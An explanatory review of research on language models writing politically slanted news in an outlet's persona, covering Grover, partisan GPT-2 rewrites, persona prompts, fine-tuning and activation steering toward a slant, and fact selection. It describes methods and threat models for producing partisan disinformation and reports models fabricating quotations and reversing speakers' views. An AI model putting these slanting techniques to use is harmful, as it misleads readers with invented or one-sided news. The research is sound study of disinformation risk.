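# Partisan news articles written by language models in the persona of a news outlet, and the disinformation risk

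## Slanted news and the first models that could write it

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a news article in the style of a particular outlet when a user asks it to act as that outlet. Researchers study this partly to learn how much of a newspaper's political character a model can reproduce, and partly because people running disinformation campaigns (deliberate efforts to mislead the public) could use it. Slanted news is much older than these models. Two newsrooms can describe the same event without saying anything false and still leave their readers with different ideas of it.

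*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares the opening paragraphs of several outlets' reports on a 2003 battle fought by American troops in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News, on the American right, reported that US forces killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight while fighting off ambushes on their convoys, in one of the deadliest firefights since the fall of Saddam Hussein. The New York Times, to its left, reported that American commanders vowed the killing of as many as 54 insurgents would serve as a lesson, and added in the same sentence that Iraqis disputed the death toll and expected anger at America to grow.

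Fact selection is the choice of which known facts an article includes. The Fox opening includes the ambushes and the prisoners but not the dispute over the death toll, while the Times opening includes the dispute but not the ambushes. Framing is the wording, order and emphasis that make the included facts suggest a reading. Both outlets printed the number 54, but "at least" makes it a minimum and "as many as" makes it a maximum. Slant is a consistent tilt of coverage towards one political side, so one paragraph cannot establish it. Some details here even run against expectation, since Fox wrote "Iraqis" and the Times wrote "insurgents". Gentzkow and Shapiro also point to how much credence each outlet gave its main source. Al Jazeera's English website opened with the commanders admitting that they had no proof of the toll, and with a hospital where the only corpses were civilians.

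A more recent article can be compared with its source document. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, described US payrolls for November as "essentially unchanged", with 6,000 fewer jobs, and put unemployment at 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Ewall-Wice's *Trump Humiliated With Bombshell Hours After Bragging Over Jobs Market* (2026), in the Daily Beast, led with the lost jobs as a "brutal hit" for the president. It also reported the lower unemployment rate and quoted the White House's list of good figures. It left out the month's gains of 13,000 jobs in manufacturing and 8,000 in construction, which Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), in the Fiscal Times, included. The omission is weak evidence of slant, because the Bureau itself reported little or no change in any major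 industry. Morrissey's *Gulp* (2026) also put the job loss in its headline, and it appeared in Hot Air, a conservative site with no evident motive to embarrass a Republican president.

An outlet's leaning is an average, and its articles vary enough to distort measures based on whole outlets. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured the slant of individual articles to compare the news that Republicans and Democrats consume on Facebook. The gap was 89 percent of the distance between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article, and 53 percent larger than outlet-level measures imply.

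Outlets also have commercial reasons to keep the average where it is. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) model a published report as n = d + s, where d is the data a newspaper receives and s is the slant it adds. They assume that readers dislike heavy slanting but also dislike news that is far from what they already believe. Where beliefs diverge, as they do in politics, competing newspapers in this model divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes. Gentzkow and Shapiro derive slant without assuming that readers like it. Readers who cannot check a report will reasonably think better of a source that agrees with what they already thought likely, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a motive to agree with them. Unlike in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition can reduce this slant, because a rival may expose the error. Under either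 explanation, a newspaper's name helps predict the text printed under it, and language models work by predicting text.

### Language models, prompts and personas

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole document is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

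The program writes by drawing a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities come from training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts a large collection of existing text well.

A base model has had only this training. Given the first half of a news story, it writes a plausible second half. Given a request for a news story, it may write more requests, because a document that begins with one request could easily continue with others. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of requests with suitable answers, and usually on ratings of its own answers, so that it carries out requests. Present-day chatbots run on instruction-tuned models.

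A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model, such as a request or half a story. A persona is the person or organization the model is meant to write as, and persona conditioning means getting the model to write as that persona, usually through an instruction in the prompt. If the persona is a newspaper, the prompt contains an outlet profile, which is a description of the outlet that can be as short as its name.

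Instruction tuning seems to give models some political bias even when the prompt names no persona. For *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 articles by human journalists. The instruction-tuned models showed a consistent political bias and differed markedly from the base models. Some of the judges that scored the articles were themselves language models, and they showed political bias too, so the size of the difference is less certain than its existence. Even so, researchers can't assume that a chatbot without a persona is neutral, or that a persona accounts for all the slant in what a chatbot writes.

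### Grover

Researchers were telling models which outlet to imitate before today's chatbots existed. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a model named Grover to study what a propagandist might do with the technology. Grover modelled five fields of a news article together, as p(domain, date, authors, headline, body). They included the outlet's web domain as a field "indirectly marking the style" of the article, so the outlet was an input to the model.

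Each field had its own opening and closing markers. To generate an article's body, a user supplied any other available fields in a fixed order, then the body's opening marker, and Grover wrote until it produced the closing marker. During training, the team randomly split each article's fields into two groups, which the model had to predict one after the other, and occasionally dropped some fields. Grover thus learned to generate any field from whichever others were present. In one example, the user gives a domain, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover writes the body, generates an author name, and then uses both to replace the headline with a more realistic one.

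The training text was 120 gigabytes of news from the 5,000 sites that Google News indexed, and the largest of the three versions had 1.5 billion parameters. Supplying the other fields made the body easier to predict. It lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The largest version reached a perplexity of 8.7. This test supplied all the fields at once, so it did not measure the effect of the outlet alone.

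Zellers and colleagues then had crowd workers rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: news from reputable sites, propaganda from known propaganda sites, and Grover's own version of each, written from the same headline, date and other details. The workers rated Grover's news below the human-written news but its propaganda above the original, with average trustworthiness rising from 2.19 to 2.42 on a three-point scale. However, they were judging whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which depends on how it is written. Propaganda sites may be easy to outdo in that respect, and the result does not show whether anyone believed the content.

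Grover was also good at recognising its own articles. A detector built on Grover and trained on 5,000 of them distinguished machine-written from human-written news with 92 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for the best alternative. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Rowan Zellers cited this as a reason to publish the model, and judged the danger limited for now because adversaries would need "extensive human labor" to direct it. But the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, and Zellers expected a serious adversary to build something bigger. The team at first shared that version only with researchers. Some months later, when other large models were already public, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues saw "little harm" in releasing it to everyone.

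### GPT-2, left and right

The crowd workers had judged Grover's style, sense and trustworthiness, but had not been asked about its politics. In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) focused on political bias. They considered an attacker who controls a news aggregator, a site like Google News that collects stories from many outlets. The attacker rewrites the incoming stories to strengthen readers' existing political leaning or to reverse it.

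Gupta and colleagues started with 139,668 articles from 15 American news sources. The articles had no political ratings, so an automatic classifier from the website The Bipartisan Press scored each one from −42 (left) to +42 (right). The team then fine-tuned two copies of a small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of texts. The team used 85,664 left-leaning articles for one copy and 44,004 right-leaning articles for the other. They then gave each copy the openings of real articles and collected 5,000 rewritten articles per side.

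The results were fluent but factually unreliable. One of the real articles reported that Donald Trump told farmers at a White House meeting that he would try to keep his immigration policies from harming the farm industry. The right-leaning rewrite changed the farm industry to the US economy and moved the meeting to San Jose. The classifier gave the rewrite a score of 5 on a scale that runs to 42, which indicates a slight lean.

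To generate complete articles, with a headline and a byline, the team fine-tuned Grover on the same collection. Grover needed no opening text, only fields such as the domain, headline and author. With Breitbart as the domain and a headline about the activist Shaun King, it produced an article that the classifier scored at 14.21 to the right. With CNN as the domain and a headline about Trump playing golf, the score was 11.01 to the left. These two scores don't isolate the effect of the outlet, because the headline and author changed along with the domain. The team did show that the generated articles as a group were nearer the extremes than human-written news.

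Eighty people then read ten pairs of excerpts each, with one excerpt in each pair written by a journalist and the other generated, and picked the one that looked human. They picked the generated excerpt 49 percent of the time for GPT-2 and 46 percent for Grover, where blind guessing would give 50. Native English speakers did best, at 43 percent for Grover, but there were only 16 of them. The excerpts were only three or four sentences long, and readers were told to ignore factual accuracy, although factual errors were the most likely sign that a text was generated. Three detection programs combined did somewhat better than guessing, with an error rate of 23 percent. The results suggest that in 2020 a short generated excerpt could pass for a journalist's work, but the experiment did not test whether a whole article could if readers were free to notice factual errors.

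To test for political bias, Gupta and colleagues gave 24 of the readers a little training in media bias and asked them to mark excerpts as left, right or "can't say". They reported that the readers identified a clear bias 92 percent of the time, but this means only that the readers chose left or right rather than "can't say". The readers agreed with the classifier about the side 63 percent of the time, modestly better than a coin toss. The short excerpts may partly explain this, since the team also found that the classifier's bias scores rose when it was given more of an article. The larger problem is that the same classifier labelled the training articles, scored the output and supplied the correct answers for the readers, and Gupta and colleagues call their reliance on it a major limitation. Their account of the attack also assumes that the articles change people's opinions, which they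 did not measure.

### From a training set to a sentence

Gupta and colleagues trained one model for each political side, which required nearly 130,000 labelled articles, a classifier to label them and two training runs. Adding a third leaning would have required another set of articles and another training run.

With an instruction-tuned model, a sentence in the prompt that names an outlet or describes its politics replaces the labelled collection, because the model's training text already contains a great deal of news and commentary on who publishes it. The user can change the article's slant by changing that sentence. The prompt can also include the facts of the event for the model to write from, whereas the GPT-2 copies had only an opening paragraph and drifted away from it. In 2019, Zellers had expected the need for human labour to slow the production of such articles. For a single article,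 that labour is now just writing the instruction, which can range from the name of a newspaper to pages of editorial rules.

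## How a model is told which outlet to be

A user can describe the outlet in the prompt with a political leaning, the outlet's name or a list of editorial rules. A developer can also train the model further on slanted articles, or change the internal numbers it computes while it writes. Some of these methods give much finer control than others.

### Leanings, names and rules

The shortest outlet profile gives only a political leaning. Trhlik and Stenetorp asked for a left-wing news article, a right-wing one or just a news article, without naming an outlet. Given a leaning, the model draws on what it learned to associate with left-wing or right-wing news from many publications. Such a request can change an article's politics, but it doesn't specify which conservative paper, for example, the model should imitate.

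An instruction to write with a political leaning can go in the user's request or in the system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever runs the service. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) tested both placements with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model wrote a Democratic and a Republican article on the same topic, then picked the one it preferred without being told which was which. When the party was in the user's request, every model picked the Democratic article more often, between 52 and 76 percent of the time. The choices were generally more even when the party was in the system prompt. Where the instruction goes therefore makes some difference to the articles, though a model's preference between them does not measure how slanted they are.

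A more specific prompt names the outlet. *DACTYL* (2025), a corpus of machine-written texts, had each model write 200 articles as a journalist at each of eight British and American outlets, including The Times, Fox News and CNN. When writing for The Times, Gemini 1.5 Flash switched to a different spelling of "analyze", which is evidence that it adapted to the outlet's country but not necessarily to the newspaper itself. The prompt also included a human-written article whose style the model had to copy, so the outlet's name was not the only clue. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) also named outlets in its prompts for rewriting Danish news.

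An outlet's name only helps if the training text contained enough by or about that outlet, as it clearly did for Fox News. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 described the channel as opposed to strict gun control and conservative on immigration, and said the channel had no specific stance on Germany as a whole. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested what twelve models associate with outlets' names. The researchers showed each model two news stories with the same content, attributed them to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong and largely similar preferences, while the smallest models had weak ones.

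The form of the name mattered too. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its X handle. Khan and colleagues measured reputation, and a model could rank an outlet highly without being able to imitate it. Still, a small model that barely distinguishes outlets by reputation probably can't imitate one well from its name alone.

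A written list of editorial rules works even for an outlet the model has never heard of, such as a new, obscure or invented one. The rules can also specify things that the outlet's name does not, such as which politicians to criticise and which words to avoid. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, accidentally published rules of this kind on its fake French news sites. However, the model must be able to follow a long description. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that richer persona descriptions moved larger models further towards the economic extremes of a political questionnaire, but had no such effect on models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. If the same is true of articles, a longer profile will not make up for using a small model.

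These profiles all describe the writer. A prompt can also describe the intended reader, which is a different instruction because a newspaper can address conservative readers without becoming conservative itself. A campaign might use both, with one persona for the outlet and others for the people it wants to reach.

A model can also be told to play a reader. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 to 5. The texts were tweets about the war in Ukraine and passages from news articles, and half of each set contained a persuasion technique such as loaded language or an appeal to fear. For tweets with these techniques, the right-leaning persona gave an average of 3.43 and the left-leaning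 persona 2.41. For tweets without them, the averages were 3.43 and 3.36. For news passages, the gap was smaller with the techniques (3.55 and 3.04) but larger without them (3.39 and 3.15). A short persona description was enough to change how a model rated the same text, but these ratings are poor evidence of what real readers would think.

### How far a prompt moves the article

Trhlik and Stenetorp also used their 56,700 generated articles to measure whether models follow a political leaning when they write. The 2,100 human-written originals were split equally among seven subjects, including politics, guns, religion and, as a control, sport. Each of the nine models received the description of every original once each with a left-wing, a right-wing and a neutral prompt.

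Classifiers then estimated the probability that each text was right-wing or left-wing. The difference between the two probabilities is the text's political alignment, PA, and the team compared each generated article with its human original:

PA = P(right) − P(left)

shift = PA(generated) − PA(human)

A positive shift means the generated article is further right than the original. Using the difference removes some of the classifier's bias, since that bias affects both texts. The team also averaged two classifiers, because one tended to err towards the left and the other towards the right.

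Four of the five instruction-tuned models moved in the requested direction, while Gemma Instruct's articles stayed near the middle whatever the prompt. The four base models did not respond consistently to the prompts. Among the models that did respond, the left-wing prompt had the larger effect. With the right-wing prompt, most models only returned to about the middle, and Llama 2-Chat was one of the few that went further. The middle is a shift of zero, which means that an article leans as much as its human original, although Trhlik and Stenetorp describe it as a centrist stance. They regenerated every output that contained a warning, so the results exclude objections to the request.

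These models date from 2024 or earlier. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested nine newer ones on a shorter task. The source material was 1,000 articles, evenly divided between left, centre and right according to AllSides, a site that rates media bias. Each model summarised every article in about 100 tokens under four different instructions: to be faithful to the original, or to write from a centrist, left or right perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary as left, centre or right. These are the shares of summaries, in percent, that received the requested label from seven of the nine models:

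| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4 | 93.5 | 17.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 |

As in 2024, models were better at writing from the left than from the right. When a summary failed to show its intended left or right leaning, it was nearly always labelled "centre" rather than the opposite leaning. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues call this centre-collapse.

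Using one evaluator throughout makes the models comparable, but its errors affect every result. The evaluator, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the nine models, and it classified human-written news poorly. On 12,000 articles, its agreement with the AllSides labels was 0.205, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like the other commercial models, it labelled too many articles as centre. This tendency will make centrist prompts look very successful and partisan prompts look weak. It may also be why even Grok 4's faithful summaries received the original article's label only 44 percent of the time. It does not explain why Grok 4 reached 83 percent on the right and DeepSeek V3.2 only 32, because the same evaluator labelled both. The ranking of the models is therefore better supported than the overall size of the shift toward the centre.

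Kennedy, Parker and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that safety training makes models cautious about partisan language. They point out that xAI, which makes Grok, stresses not refusing controversial requests. The 100-token length of the summaries could also be partly responsible, since it leaves little room for slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports a similar effect in browsers that summarise the news.

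### Slant without an instruction

A model asked to write as a right-wing outlet already has a default slant. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, tested which side seven models favor when the prompt doesn't name one. They gave each model ten short interview statements on a political topic, some from the left and some from the right, and asked for a news article that quoted them accurately. The ratio of left to right statements varied from 1:9 to 9:1. With 31 topics, five ratios, two levels of explicitness and five articles for each combination, the seven models wrote 10,850 articles.

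Before the models wrote the articles, Yoo and Shin had them choose between paired left and right statements. Six of the seven strongly preferred the left statements, and GPT-4o chose them 98 percent of the time. The articles were much less one-sided. A version of DeepSeek-R1 still leaned left in 62 percent of its articles, but 47 percent of GPT-4o's leaned right. A model's answers to direct political questions are evidently a poor guide to the slant of articles it writes from other people's opinions.

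Most models went along with the majority of the statements, but some did so less when the majority was on the right. Yoo and Shin measured this as

Δ = P(left article | left statements in the minority) − P(right article | right statements in the minority)

A model that treats both minorities alike scores zero. The DeepSeek model scored 0.254, so it sided with a left-wing minority 25 percentage points more often than with a right-wing one. GPT-3.5 scored 0.161 and Mistral Small 0.071. The other four, including GPT-4o at −0.008, had scores around zero or too uncertain to show a clear bias. The usual left-wing slant is thus a tendency of some models, and the supplied material can outweigh it.

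When the statements were evenly split, only 11 percent of the articles were neutral. The system prompt may have lowered this figure, because it described the model as a journalist "not obligated to maintain neutrality". Yoo and Shin argue from statistical tests that the slant came from the models and not from the prompt. The tests show that the models differed from one another under the same prompt, but not how many neutral articles they would have written under a different one.

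The models also misquoted people. Between 33 and 38 percent of the quotations reversed the speaker's political side, although the prompt had forbidden distortion. For the DeepSeek model, 67 percent of these reversals presented a right-wing speaker as left-wing, compared with 52 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did the scoring, and it agreed almost perfectly with two human raters on 150 articles, but all 150 were about immigration and came from one model. Even if the true rate is somewhat lower, someone who supplies a model with facts and quotations cannot assume that the article will report them accurately.

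### Training a model towards a slant

Further training changes a model's parameters, so that it has the slant without being instructed in a prompt. Gupta and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2020, and later work repeated it with other models. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the training of two models on partisan news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved in the direction of the text's slant. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, trained a LeftWingGPT on publications such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and a RightWingGPT on publications such as National Review and The American Conservative. The training data also included excerpts from books, and answers that GPT-3.5 had generated for the purpose. The right-wing model moved right on all four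 political tests. Neither Feng, Park and colleagues' questionnaire nor Rozado's tests involved writing an article.

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, trained a model to write slanted news and tried to control the amount of slant. They were interested in publishers that want livelier articles without changing their editorial line. Their data included 5,656 news events for which AllSides had collected the opening paragraphs of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

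The training of their model, Llama 3 8B, had two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to turn the centrist paragraph into the left-leaning one. In direct preference optimization, it saw the left-leaning and right-leaning versions together, and the training made the left-leaning version more probable relative to the other. To get a milder slant, the team trained a second model on a weighted sum of both preferences:

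reward = w(left) · r(left) + w(right) · r(right)

Here r(left) and r(right) score how well a text satisfies each preference, and the weights set how much each one counts. On 534 test events, Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the model trained only towards the left an average of 1.29 points further left than the centrist originals, and the model with equal weights 0.16 points further left. Intermediate weights should produce intermediate slants, but these two results don't show how smoothly the slant changes with the weights.

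Cheng and colleagues trained their model on examples from left-leaning outlets, so it learned how those outlets write. They call this "targeting left-leaning audiences", but the training used no measurements of readers.

They also tested whether a prompt could do the same job by asking ChatGPT to balance engagement against polarization in various proportions. The output hardly changed with the proportions. Matching a proportion is harder than leaning in one direction, so a prompt may be enough to get a right-wing article even if it can't produce one that is 30 percent right-wing.

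In a manual review of 983 generated articles, Cheng and colleagues found signs of invented content in only 3 percent. The model was rewriting finished New York Times articles, which supplied all the facts, so the figure does not apply to a model writing from a headline. The figure may also depend on what counts as invention. In one published example, the Times reporter paraphrased the historian Robert Dallek as saying that Donald Trump was hurting his own credibility by flaunting his access to coronavirus tests. A model trained purely for engagement turned this into a similar sentence that it presented as a direct quotation from Dallek. A reviewer looking for false facts could easily miss this kind of change, which an editor would catch.

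### Steering from inside

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes a common way to find a political direction. A researcher runs pairs of politically opposed texts through the model, averages the activations at one layer for each side, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes pushes the text towards one side. The paper used this technique to reduce bias, but it works just as well for adding bias.

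Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked directly for the party of a tweet's author, the model was right 64 percent of the time. Its activations contained much more information about party than its answers did. Tam trained a simple classifier on each of the model's 32 layers, and each classifier's weights define a direction, w, at that layer. At layer 18, a Republican's tweet scored higher along w than a Democrat's in 94.5 percent of random pairs. A direction found by subtracting the averages, as in *Steering Towards Fairness*, reached only 71.5 percent.

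To steer the model, Tam changed the activations h at layer 18 while it was writing:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes towards Republican text and a negative one towards Democratic text. The change was 15 to 30 percent of the size of h. Tam tried this on 150 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences about contested issues. When pushed left, the model completed a sentence about Medicare for All by describing comprehensive insurance for every American. When pushed right, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, but Tam could not trace the statement. Such inventions recurred, typically with a real person or organisation from the appropriate side. They appeared even at the lowest strength, so damage to the model from steering does not fully explain them.

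The steering was not fully reliable. The model generated text against repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. When steered right on adding judges to the Supreme Court, it generated text calling the idea "a power grab by Trump". Removing the partisan direction did not always make the text neutral either, and Tam takes this as a sign that some of the model's partisanship lies outside that direction.

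Steering has clear limits as a way of imitating an outlet. It requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. Tam's direction also separates two parties, not two newspapers, and the outputs were short completions from one small model. The experiment is more useful for explaining why a few words in a prompt can have a large effect, since a model that already represents partisanship this distinctly needs only a cue.

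### Why the results disagree

These studies reached seemingly contradictory results, mostly because they set different tasks. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues asked for a very short summary of an existing article, and found that models moved towards the centre. Yoo and Shin supplied ten openly political opinions and told their models that they did not have to be neutral, and the models hardly ever wrote a neutral article.

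Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of the experiments, so its results can be compared. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, it got the requested label for at most 25 percent of its left summaries and 10 percent of its right ones, as did every other open-weight model except Ministral. Human readers recognized its slant more often in Kennedy, Imani and colleagues' study. Ten annotators read 500 articles that seven models had written from economic headlines as a socialist, capitalist or neutral journalist, with giveaway words such as "socialism" masked. They identified the intended stance 75 percent of the time overall and 84 percent of the time for Llama, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Tam was also able to make the same model write openly partisan text. Since Llama 3.1 8B can write slanted text, its poor results in the summary experiment must come from the short format, the party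 labels or the evaluator, but the available results do not separate these three.

Studies also disagree about whether models follow left-wing or right-wing instructions better. Both studies that measured left-wing and right-wing news writing found that models followed the left-wing instruction better. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite when seven open-weight models answered a political questionnaire under 200,000 personas. Adding a right-authoritarian label to the persona moved every model in the intended direction, and usually further than a left-libertarian label did. The left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economic questions.

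A difference in measurement could explain this. Bernardelle and colleagues measured how far a model moved from its own starting point, while the news studies measured where the text ended up. A model that starts on the left can move far to the right and still end up only at the centre. This explanation fits Trhlik and Stenetorp's results well, but none of these studies tested it by measuring both quantities on the same articles.

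Even with the same articles, instructions and evaluator, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 differed by 51 percentage points on right-wing summaries. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, especially a successor with different safety training. The prompts in these comparisons also specified only a political leaning, not an outlet. Fox News and National Review are both on the right, so a model could score perfectly on all of these tests without being able to tell them apart.

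## Choosing facts: how an article can be slanted and still true

Most of the experiments described so far scored the political leaning of a finished text. Those scores combine the effects of the facts in the text and the words used to describe them. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for tracking slant in the news, warns that a biased choice of either can mislead readers and is hard for traditional fact-checking tools to detect.

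To measure fact selection by itself, start with a pool F, the facts a writer knows about an event, and a subset S that the writer prints. Each fact favours one side of a dispute, favours the other side, or is neutral. The slant of a set of facts is

slant(S) = (facts for − facts against) / (all facts in S)

and the part of it that comes from selection is

slant(S) − slant(F)

The subtraction is necessary because the known facts are not always balanced. If eight out of ten known facts count against a bill, an article that mostly reports facts against it may be representative.

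### A worked example

In an invented example, a state senate has passed a bill to make buses free, and reporters at two outlets know the same ten facts about it.

| Fact | Direction | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regular commuter would save $900 a year | for | prints | prints |
| Ridership rose 30 percent in a trial city | for | prints | omits |
| Boarding took half as long in the trial | for | prints | omits |
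| The bus drivers' union supports the bill | for | prints | omits |
| Free buses would cost the state $200 million a year | against | prints | prints |
| The bill has funding for only two years | against | omits | prints |
| Most new riders in the trial used to walk or cycle | against | omits | prints |
| A third of the state's counties have no buses | against | omits | prints |
| The senate vote was 21 to 19 | neutral | prints | prints |
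| The bill would take effect in July | neutral | omits | omits |

The pool has a slant of zero. Outlet A prints four facts for the bill, one against and one neutral, so its slant is (4 − 1)/6 = +0.5. Outlet B prints one for, four against and one neutral, for a slant of −0.5. Both articles pass a fact-check, and half the facts in each also appear in the other.

Calling the cost "a staggering $200 million" would be framing by Outlet B. Changing the figure to $2 billion would be distortion, and adding a quotation from a senator who never spoke would be invention. The line between selection and distortion is less clear when a writer omits part of a fact. For example, leaving out the words "in a trial city" would turn the 30 percent rise into a false claim about the whole state.

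The formula is crude. It gives the union's support the same weight as $200 million a year. It treats the facts as independent, although the rise in ridership is less impressive if most new riders used to walk. It also ignores the order of the facts, so an article containing all ten scores zero even if everything against the bill is in the last paragraph. And Outlet A could halve its score to 0.25 by adding six more neutral facts, without adding anything against the bill.

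A bigger practical problem is that nobody has a complete list of the facts behind a real news story. Researchers usually compare what different outlets published about the same story instead, but this comparison misses any fact that every outlet left out.

### What human outlets leave out

Outlets also choose which stories to cover and how much attention to give them, a practice researchers call agenda setting. Fact selection happens within a story, so a reader has to compare articles to notice it.

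Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *All Things Considered*, made this comparison for American news. They divided articles into events, each consisting of an action and the people or things involved in it. In one example, the Washington Post and the New York Post covered President Biden's call for new gun laws after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Both reported his remark that people couldn't buy a cannon when the Second Amendment passed. The New York Post added that fact-checkers had repeatedly called this false, while the Washington Post included a survivor's plea to the president for safer schools. A newspaper can quote a politician accurately and still mislead its readers by omitting the correction.

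Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, labelled 50 articles about either the shooting or the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. They classed 828 of the 3,035 events as partisan, meaning that the event helped the outlet's own side or hurt the other one. Over 95 percent of these events appeared in only one side's articles. That figure partly reflects the definition, because Liu and colleagues generally count an event as background if both sides report it. The annotators' agreement on individual events was only 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

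Liu and colleagues found better evidence in a second test, in which they trained a model to predict an article's political side from its events. On a larger collection of articles, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100, was 64 when it saw one article at a time and 89 when it could compare articles about the same story. Some of the improvement may come from the fact that it is easier to tell which of two articles is further left than to place one by itself. But removing the partisan events also hurt the predictions more than removing the same number of random events. The choice of events therefore reveals something about an outlet's politics, although Liu and colleagues do not claim that the politics caused the choice.

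Outlets also print facts that are inconvenient for their own side. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Crossing the Aisle*, counted these too, in 152 pairs of articles from opposite sides. Of 25,876 events, 6,432 were partisan and 2,079 were counter-partisan, meaning that they helped the other side or hurt the outlet's own. The formula from the bus example gives a slant of only 0.17 towards the outlet's own side, mainly because two-thirds of the events were neutral. Among the others, partisan events outnumbered counter-partisan ones by three to one, close to the four to one in the invented articles. The more extreme outlets were more one-sided than the moderate ones.

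Zou and colleagues tested three explanations for why outlets print inconvenient facts. The first is that some facts are too newsworthy to omit. In support of this, counter-partisan events were more likely than partisan ones to be covered by both sides, especially counter-partisan events in left-leaning outlets. The second is that large outlets want to keep a broad audience. Outlets with more web traffic were more balanced, but the correlation was modest, at −0.35. The third is that outlets print inconvenient facts when the facts are particularly emotional, but the researchers found no strong support for this.

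The evidence on where outlets place facts in an article is less clear. Zou and colleagues found that partisan events came slightly earlier than average in articles from both sides, and that right-leaning outlets tended to put counter-partisan events near the end. Liu and colleagues had found partisan events more often in the later parts of right-leaning articles, but their sample was much smaller and covered only two subjects, so the larger study is probably the better guide.

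These results mean that a model that includes only the facts favourable to a conservative newspaper's side will produce an article more one-sided than most of what the newspaper publishes. To imitate the newspaper well, the model also has to include some unfavourable facts, preferably the ones the newspaper would have considered too important to omit.

### Giving a model a fixed set of facts

There is little direct evidence on whether models can slant an article by choosing facts. The obvious experiment would give a model a pool of facts, ask it to write as a particular outlet, limit the length so that it has to leave some out, and record which ones it includes. None of the experiments covered here did all of this. Kennedy and colleagues analysed the wording of the summaries in *Left, Right, or Center?*, but not which facts the summaries included.

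*NewsLens* (2026) examines omissions by having two model personas, one progressive and one conservative, read the same article. The system then lists what each reading leaves out and what neither addresses. For articles about Kashmir, neither reading addressed independent verification of the casualty figures or the long-term prospects for diplomacy. The test covered 15 articles, a sample described in the paper as too small for statistical conclusions.

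*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a news outlet's persona changes which facts a model chooses. Its benchmark has 160 scenarios in which an institution informs someone who has a decision to make, such as a family choosing a health plan. Each scenario has six facts, three that favour the institution's aim and three that do not. Twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, summarised the same facts, given in the same order, once from a neutral instruction and once as an employee of an institution that wanted, for example, to increase enrolment.

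They measured selection separately from wording:

selection = (share of favourable facts included) − (share of adverse facts included)

Outlet A in the bus example would score 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75. Giving the models a goal hardly changed their scores; the largest increase was 0.03. On average, the models included 99.6 percent of the adverse facts under the neutral instruction and 98.5 percent with the goal.

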